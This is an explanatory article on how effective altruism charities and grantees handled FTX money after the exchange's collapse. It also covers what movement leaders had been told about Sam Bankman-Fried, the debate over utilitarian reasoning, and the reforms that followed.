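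She ignored an email supposedly from the estate because it looked like a scam. She later emailed the estate for months and got no answer. In October 2025 she sent the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity she chose partly because FTX had shown no interest in American poverty. This did nothing for FTX's customers, but it kept the money away from the causes FTX had wanted to fund. She thinks people in her exact position have a strong obligation to do the same, but would excuse anyone who faced real hardship. She also counts taxes and the cost of moving home after a grant falls through as money already spent.

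### What the charities did

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, had one of the easier decisions because it had not spent most of its $1.25 million grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the grant "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside and in 2024 returned the grant to the estate, less legal and administrative expenses. ARC acknowledged that the question was harder for organisations that had spent their grants on projects they would not otherwise have started.

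Effective Ventures (EV), the linked UK and US charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed in a late 2023 settlement to repay the FTX estate $26,786,503, which was everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV paid with FTX money it still had and with money from donors who had agreed to that use, so it could tell other donors that their gifts wouldn't go to the estate. It then announced that its projects would become independent organisations over the next year or two.

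EV had also received some FTX money in 2018 and 2019 and did not have to repay it. A commenter who followed the case thought that the estate would have had trouble recovering the 2018 payments, mostly because they were more than four years old, and that the 2019 payments were too small to sue over. According to another comment, on *Habryka's Quick takes*, the court papers for the US settlement described suing EV's many smaller re-grantees as uneconomical.

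GiveWell received $1.5 million of FTX money through the New Venture Fund and sent it on to its top charities in May 2022. The FTX estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, and in return the charities faced no claims over that money.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research on risks to humanity's survival, also settled with the estate and published the outcome to inform other grantees who might face claims.

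Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and could not easily return it, because it had spent or committed almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, asked its two biggest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing bills. Lightcone then offered the estate about $700,000. The estate rejected the offer, made no counter-offer, and sued in May 2024 for about $5 million.

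The extra $1 million was a deposit FTX had put up for a property purchase. Habryka said Lightcone had never owned the money. It was still with the title company, he said, because the purchase closed a week before FTX went bankrupt and the people who should have taken the deposit back had gone. He also admitted that Lightcone had not answered some of the estate's messages in 2023. Every lawyer he interviewed had advised him to wait, but he later thought this had been something of a mistake.

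Lightcone had settled the case for $1.7 million by late 2024, according to Habryka's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024). He describes that as around half of what Lightcone had received from the Future Fund, though it is closer to two-fifths of the $4 million. Legal fees took another 15%, or roughly $600,000, bringing the total cost to over three times what Lightcone had first offered.

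Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million, mostly as an advance. Tallinn would pay only half of any future donation recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. The money for Lightcone's creditors at FTX therefore came largely out of future donations to AI safety.

It is less clear how the estate's inquiry into the Center for AI Safety ended. In October 2023 the estate asked the court for a subpoena for the San Francisco nonprofit's records, saying that FTX had sent it at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). There appear to be no public reports of a lawsuit or a settlement since. The two sides may have settled quietly, as a $6.5 million claim would have been small enough for the routine settlement procedure the estate had proposed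 for smaller claims. Finance Magnates reported that the estate cut the procedure's proposed ceiling from $10 million to $7 million after a government bankruptcy watchdog objected.

### How much the estate recovered, and when it had to stop

An independent examiner reported to the bankruptcy court in 2024 that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without litigation. EV's payment would account for about 38% of that. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. They started with the largest and concluded that the smallest would cost more to pursue than they could bring in. The examiner didn't say below what amount this applied, and many people with grants under $50,000 had received demand letters, so small grantees couldn't be sure that the estate wouldn't pursue them.

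Grantees' position improved in November 2024, when the estate's deadline for bringing new claims in the US passed, two years after the bankruptcy filing. (This period is separate from the two years before the filing, which determine the payments the estate can sue over.) Sending a demand letter or negotiating afterward didn't extend the deadline. The estate could still pursue grantees it had already sued and those who had signed a tolling agreement, which gives the other side more time to sue.

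Grantees outside the US may have been slightly less certain that they could keep the money. One in New Zealand planned to wait out that country's six-year limit before feeling completely safe, but doubted that FTX's lawyers would hire a New Zealand firm to recover a small grant. Another recipient waited until the US deadline had passed, then gave the entire grant to GiveWell's top charities and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people.

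### Whether customers got their money back

ARC had reserved the right to change its mind if customers and creditors were unexpectedly repaid in full. By the time the court approved FTX's bankruptcy plan in October 2024, former customers could expect to receive between 118% and 142% of their claims, CryptoSlate reported. Fortune (2025) attributes the improvement to the estate's advisers finding missing assets, the recovery in crypto prices, and the sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic for more than $880 million.

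Those percentages use prices from 11 November 2022, when crypto was very cheap. A customer with $10,000 in cash on the exchange would be repaid in full, plus at least $1,800 for the wait. A customer with one bitcoin would get perhaps 120% of its price that day. The price had risen sixfold by 2025, according to Elizabeth, so that payment would buy only a fifth of a bitcoin.

There is a reasonable case for using prices from the filing date. Doing so values every creditor's claim by the same standard, and FTX didn't have all the coins its customers thought they owned. Paying bitcoin holders at later prices would have left less for people who had held dollars. But the bitcoin holders believed they owned bitcoin, and without the fraud many would have kept it as the price rose. Grantees can argue that customers recovered the dollar value of their losses without the grant money, but customers who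 measure their losses in coins can fairly disagree.

Payments to creditors have also taken years. According to *FTX Creditors Face 16 Jun Cutoff Ahead of July Payout* (2026), the trust that now handles them scheduled another round to begin on 31 July 2026 and asked the court to let it cut its reserve for disputed claims from $2.4 billion to $1.8 billion.

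## What EA leaders had been told about Bankman-Fried, and who was responsible

As it became clear that FTX had misused its customers' money, people in the movement began asking what their leaders had known. Critics charged that leaders knew about the fraud, that they ignored signs of bad character and poor financial controls, and that they promoted Bankman-Fried in public despite having doubts. Almost nothing supports the claim that any leader knew about the fraud, but several had heard bad things about him.

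### The 2018 walkout at Alameda

Most of the warnings go back to Alameda's first months. Bankman-Fried started the firm in autumn 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Most of the early staff and money came from the effective altruism movement. The currency trader Luke Ding invested $6 million and Jaan Tallinn lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether, according to TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*.

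Naia Bouscal, then a software engineer at Alameda, recalled that the firm made roughly $10–30 million by exploiting a gap between bitcoin prices in Japan and elsewhere, then lost nearly all of it through bad trades and mismanagement. In early April 2018, four executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned as chief executive. In a planning document that TIME obtained, they accused him of misreporting numbers and keeping poor results from investors, and warned that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." Bankman-Fried refused the next day, and the four left along with about half of the 30 staff.

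Few people outside Alameda knew these details until Kerry Vaughan, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for four years, wrote about them on Twitter as FTX collapsed. He explained his claims in the comments on the resignation letter from Beckstead and colleagues. Friends at Alameda had told him that Bankman-Fried took extreme risks, had weak controls over transfers and didn't separate investors' money from the firm's own. He also said that Bankman-Fried had registered the company in his name alone after agreeing to share it.

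Former employees then corrected him and each other. One who had left in 2018 thought the complaint about risk was the most accurate part, though not much of a secret, and denied that there was any "elaborate conspiracy". They disagreed most about whether severance agreements had barred people from criticising Bankman-Fried. The employee who left in 2018 said their agreement had no such clause. Someone who had helped negotiate the terms also said there was no such clause and was fairly confident that this was true for everyone, but admitted to having a bad memory. Vaughan's informant had refused to sign partly because they believed the clause was there, and accepted that it might have been removed later without their knowledge.

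The people who signed are better witnesses to whether the clause existed, so it probably didn't. The informant had a stronger point about ownership. When the managers tried to buy Bankman-Fried out, he bought them out instead, and because he alone held legal title, he had far more bargaining power than he should have had. But the informant hadn't taken part in those negotiations either.

Another employee who quit that spring thought TIME had made Bankman-Fried look worse than he was. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, this person described him as a bad manager who played video games during meetings but didn't mind staff telling applicants not to join. Alameda even paid the employee for a stake in the firm that nobody had yet put in writing. The employee agreed that the accounting was bad, and thought this was the one sign from which they could plausibly have predicted trouble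 at FTX.

### Whether any leader knew about the fraud

FTX opened in spring 2019, so it had no customers when people left Alameda in April 2018. None of those who warned EA leaders told TIME that they had reported a specific crime or foreseen anything on the scale of what happened at FTX, and nobody accused the leaders of committing a crime.

After the collapse, EV hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz held dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of documents and messages. EV US's chief executive, Zach Robinson, announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023) that the firm had found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud. The finding covers MacAskill and Beckstead, who were trustees. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the inquiry, confirmed it the next day. He added that Ellison, Wang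 and Singh had testified that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. Their testimony also covers people outside EV, such as Karnofsky and the other three members of the Future Fund team.

EV paid for this investigation but has never published the report, because it says doing so would expose confidential witnesses and give up legal privilege. Outsiders can't check how thorough Mintz was. Still, the testimony came from three people who had a strong incentive to help prosecutors find more culprits. Forecasters with no stake in the movement also missed the danger. In March 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of FTX defaulting on any customer funds that year at 1.3%.

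But Mintz's published finding concerns only the fraud. Someone could have known for years that Bankman-Fried lied to his business partners without suspecting that he was spending customers' deposits.

### The warnings about his character

According to TIME, at least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. The magazine relied on four people familiar with the conversations and on emails it had seen. Its sources said that Mac Aulay and others also warned Beckstead and Karnofsky. The people who gave these warnings said that Bankman-Fried lied, refused to adopt standard business practices and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. One person wrote in an email that they had raised concerns about his trustworthiness directly with MacAskill, who had dismissed them as "rumor".

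The most damaging allegation also has some of the weakest evidence. Bouscal told the magazine that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay during a phone call in late 2018. This was Bouscal's impression of a call between two other people, though Bouscal was waiting with Mac Aulay at Stockholm airport and spoke to her right after it. MacAskill later told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg that he had no memory of threatening anyone. He said he had since contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the call was heated but didn't think he had meant to intimidate them. He also remembered the call being about something other than Alameda, which one listener found very hard to believe.

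MacAskill and Beckstead both declined to answer the magazine's detailed questions while the Mintz investigation was under way, and Karnofsky didn't respond to them. MacAskill gave his own account a year later in podcasts and in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024). He said that people who left Alameda had described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and inclined to double down, and that they had expected the company to fail. When Alameda and FTX became hugely successful, he concluded that those people had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured.

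He had some support for this. The investor closest to the dispute kept money in Alameda, though less of it. Former critics traded on FTX, advised the Future Fund or took its grants, and several confirmed to MacAskill after the collapse that they had changed their minds. But a commenter pointed out that everyone who stayed friendly with FTX also kept access to its money, so their friendliness is poor evidence of what they thought of its founder. Another noticed that every complaint MacAskill listed was about competence, while the magazine's sources said they had warned him about ethics. MacAskill doesn't seem to have resolved that discrepancy.

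His explanation is weakest for the complaints about honesty. Lying to investors can help a company grow, so FTX's success was no evidence against the claim that Bankman-Fried lied to them, though it was good evidence against a prediction that he would go broke.

The two accounts also give different reasons for Bankman-Fried's departure from the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, though both may be partly true. According to the magazine, his behaviour had led senior people to debate whether he should stay. MacAskill said that the closest investor saw no need to remove Bankman-Fried, and that an employee suggested Bankman-Fried step down because he added little to the board and the centre now employed people who had fallen out with him.

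Beckstead's silence leaves a larger gap in the public record. He became head of the FTX Foundation in November 2021 and could have asked then who sat on FTX's board and who ran its finances. MacAskill now thinks that learning how badly FTX was governed, with no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer, would have helped much more than pooling opinions about Bankman-Fried. A commenter asked him what checks Beckstead had made and whether anyone had raised the lack of a functioning board, but neither MacAskill nor Beckstead appears to have answered publicly.

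### Why the warnings didn't travel

Yudkowsky said that in 2021 he asked people he considered EA leaders about Bankman-Fried, to find out whether he was a hard bargainer who kept agreements or someone who broke them. By his account, they told him that the early breakup at Alameda had been hard and that those who left felt cheated. Nobody mentioned a broken agreement or poor controls, so he tentatively concluded that Bankman-Fried kept his word.

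Lightcone's Oliver Habryka was surprised to read this. Almost everyone he had talked to had told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people, and Habryka had passed the warning on to many colleagues. His sources also called Bankman-Fried vindictive. They seemed afraid of what he would do if he found out who they were, and they gave details only in confidence. Habryka witnessed the warnings and the fear first-hand, but he knew about the conduct behind them mostly from hearsay.

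Vaughan found Yudkowsky's account credible and conceded that fewer leaders had known the details than he had believed. He was still confident that MacAskill and Beckstead had known them.

Someone else who had known of Bankman-Fried's "bad character" asked what they should have done. They had warned people privately, but they had nothing to show the authorities, and going public would have bordered on slander and made a powerful enemy. In late 2021, another person had estimated a 10% yearly risk that FTX would lose customers' funds through hacks or bad investments. They told one colleague about several worrying signs, including heavy spending to prop up FTX's own token, and later found that the colleague had forgotten most of what they had said.

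It's hard to blame people in that position much, since each had a piece of gossip and a good reason to keep quiet. MacAskill and Beckstead deserve more blame because they had heard from several people directly and were lending Bankman-Fried their names.

### Praising him in public

In a 2022 podcast, MacAskill called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam [Bankman-Fried]". When Elon Musk was buying Twitter that year, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to him as a possible partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

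He also wrote that it was "awesome" that Bankman-Fried was a vegan who drove a Corolla. Habryka had complained about this sort of coverage at the time, because he knew that Bankman-Fried lived in one of the most lavish properties in the Bahamas. MacAskill, who had visited it, says in his defence that Bankman-Fried shared the $30 million penthouse with nine others, and that a tenth of the price was a trivial part of the $20 billion fortune Bankman-Fried planned to give away. Singh had also told MacAskill that FTX couldn't find other suitable housing.

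That arithmetic is fine, but readers who heard about the Corolla and not the penthouse got a false picture of how Bankman-Fried lived. MacAskill says he believed what he said and now hates that he helped Bankman-Fried's reputation. He also admits he had "issues with him", especially his overconfidence, and knew Bankman-Fried might be difficult to work with. MacAskill therefore promoted him despite some doubts, but there is no good evidence that he thought Bankman-Fried was a crook.

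MacAskill condemned the apparent misuse of deposits within days, in *A personal statement on FTX* (MacAskill, 2022), then said little for well over a year. He was ready to publish a fuller account in March 2023, but Mintz objected that it could influence other witnesses and came close to threatening to resign over it.

### The two trustees with ties to FTX

Beckstead and MacAskill both sat on the board of EV's UK charity, which received FTX money, while Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry in December 2022. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) identifies the two men by these roles, not by name. It found that people couldn't always tell whether the men were acting for the charity or the foundation, and that the charity didn't require new trustees to disclose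 possible conflicts of interest until October 2022. It found no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests or that any conflict over FTX funds had gone unmanaged.

Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed this as a finding of "no wrongdoing". That is fair but incomplete, because the Charity Commission also found that the charity hadn't followed its own financial policies as its income grew. The praise for trustees who "acted diligently and quickly" refers to what they did after FTX collapsed. The inquiry didn't look into what anyone had heard about Alameda.

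### Taking money from someone you distrust

A commenter asked Habryka why Lightcone had accepted a Future Fund grant, given his warnings. He replied that he was willing to take money from people he thought immoral, provided they gave it openly and willingly. He said he preferred to in this case, because every dollar Lightcone took from Bankman-Fried left a dollar from better funders for someone else, and because he expected FTX's money to come with more freedom. He was warier of a long relationship, so he encouraged Lightcone to borrow from a different funder when it bought a property.

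The first part of this argument makes sense if the donor's character is the only problem. It fails if the money is stolen, because then it comes from customers. A charity that takes the money also improves the donor's reputation, which made the warnings about Bankman-Fried harder to believe.

Another commenter proposed that grantees publicly state their reservations about a funder when they accept a grant, so that nobody would read acceptance as endorsement. The funder would then either stop paying or show that it tolerates criticism, and over time outsiders could see which funders punished their critics. Someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, said that it had often criticised Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, apparently without hurting its chances of more money.

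This seems a good habit for an organisation with several funders. It would be much harder for a student with one small grant. It also wouldn't have made the Alameda stories public, since Habryka's sources had spoken to him in confidence.

Others thought the demand for vigilance had gone too far. One argued that no modern economy could function if people had to check the moral character of everyone they did business with. The best reply was that the duty to check depends on how much you rely on the person, so a charity with four big donors can look into each of them even though a shop needn't investigate a customer.

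### Whether utilitarian reasoning led to the fraud

Utilitarians judge actions by how much wellbeing they produce, and Bankman-Fried said in interviews that he would accept some strange conclusions from that view. A commenter on MacAskill's reflections argued that a group drawn mostly from the effective altruism movement had committed the fraud at least partly because of this kind of reasoning. They added that effective altruists made up about a millionth of the world's population but had committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds ever. That comparison depends on a very short list of frauds and, apparently, on a single case.

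A more careful version concerns risk. Bankman-Fried thought an altruist should take big gambles, because each extra billion dollars does about as much good as the one before. A commenter under the resignation letter replied that this assumes the worst outcome is zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that a donor can keep $1 billion or take an even chance of $3 billion or nothing. The gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average, so he should take it. If losing would also cost other people $2 billion, the average falls to $0.5 billion and he should refuse. On this view, Bankman-Fried got the utilitarian calculation wrong by leaving out other people's losses.

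Karnofsky was asked in November 2022 whether fraud could be justified if it raised huge amounts for good causes, and he answered "No." He disliked ends-justify-the-means reasoning and thought effective altruism worked best with plenty of moderation and respect for other moral views. His views don't show what Bankman-Fried believed.

Yudkowsky offered a rival explanation the same week. He guessed that Alameda had made a huge mistake in mid-2022 and that its leaders were too proud to admit it. Someone coldly maximising donations would have let Alameda fail and kept FTX, a valuable business that could fund charities for decades. People in finance have often covered up losses and hoped to win the money back, without any philosophy motivating them.

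Yudkowsky's guess explains FTX's last few months fairly well, but it explains less about how the fraud began, since prosecutors dated it from 2019, long before there was a disaster to hide. He didn't clear the movement of all responsibility, because he worried that some people who learn to sacrifice their own needs for the greater good also learn to give up the rules that protect others.

A former colleague at Alameda thought Bankman-Fried had always cared more about power than about doing good, but told readers to give this opinion almost no weight. MacAskill says he should have presented common-sense moral rules as central to effective altruism, instead of mentioning them mainly to correct misunderstandings. He adds that people had misgivings about Bankman-Fried but, as far as he has heard, not about Ellison, Wang or Singh. Because these three accomplices seemed decent, it is harder to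 blame the fraud on Bankman-Fried's personality alone. Utilitarian ideas may well have helped them excuse the fraud, but nobody has shown that they would have acted honestly without those ideas.

### Which reforms people adopted

Commenters proposed an investigative newspaper for the movement, a prediction market on rumours, and a rule that funders set aside the money as soon as they promise a grant. None of these seems to have become standard. EV made more conventional changes, which Robinson describes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. It hired chief executives, lawyers and more experienced finance staff, replaced every member of both boards, and strengthened its conflict-of-interest rules and whistleblower protections. It also stopped projects from spending grants before the money arrived, as some had done with FTX's promised grants in 2022.

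EV now checks the background of anyone likely to donate more than $50,000, and it gives more weight to judgments of character. Robinson doubts that these changes would have exposed FTX's fraud, because he thinks that would have taken at least an expert audit. He's probably right, but a charity can distance itself from a donor without proving fraud.

The largest proposal that EV rejected was a public investigation. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* (2024) quotes Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from EV's board over the handling of FTX. She wanted outsiders to examine the leaders' mistakes and publish what they found, and she regarded the Mintz inquiry as narrow and mainly about EV's legal exposure. Robinson answered that witnesses would talk only in confidence, so the investigator could not publish enough to convince anyone. The Mintz inquiry and related work had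 already cost over $750,000 in legal fees. Robinson's objection about confidentiality has some force, but an investigator could still have published a finding on whether the 2018 warnings reached particular leaders, without naming who gave them. No such investigation appears to have taken place by late 2026.

Splitting EV into separate charities was also a reform, since one project's donor could no longer endanger the rest. It has only partly worked, because by August 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism had become the parent of EA Funds, another former EV project, and EA Funds' grants were again causing problems for the Centre.
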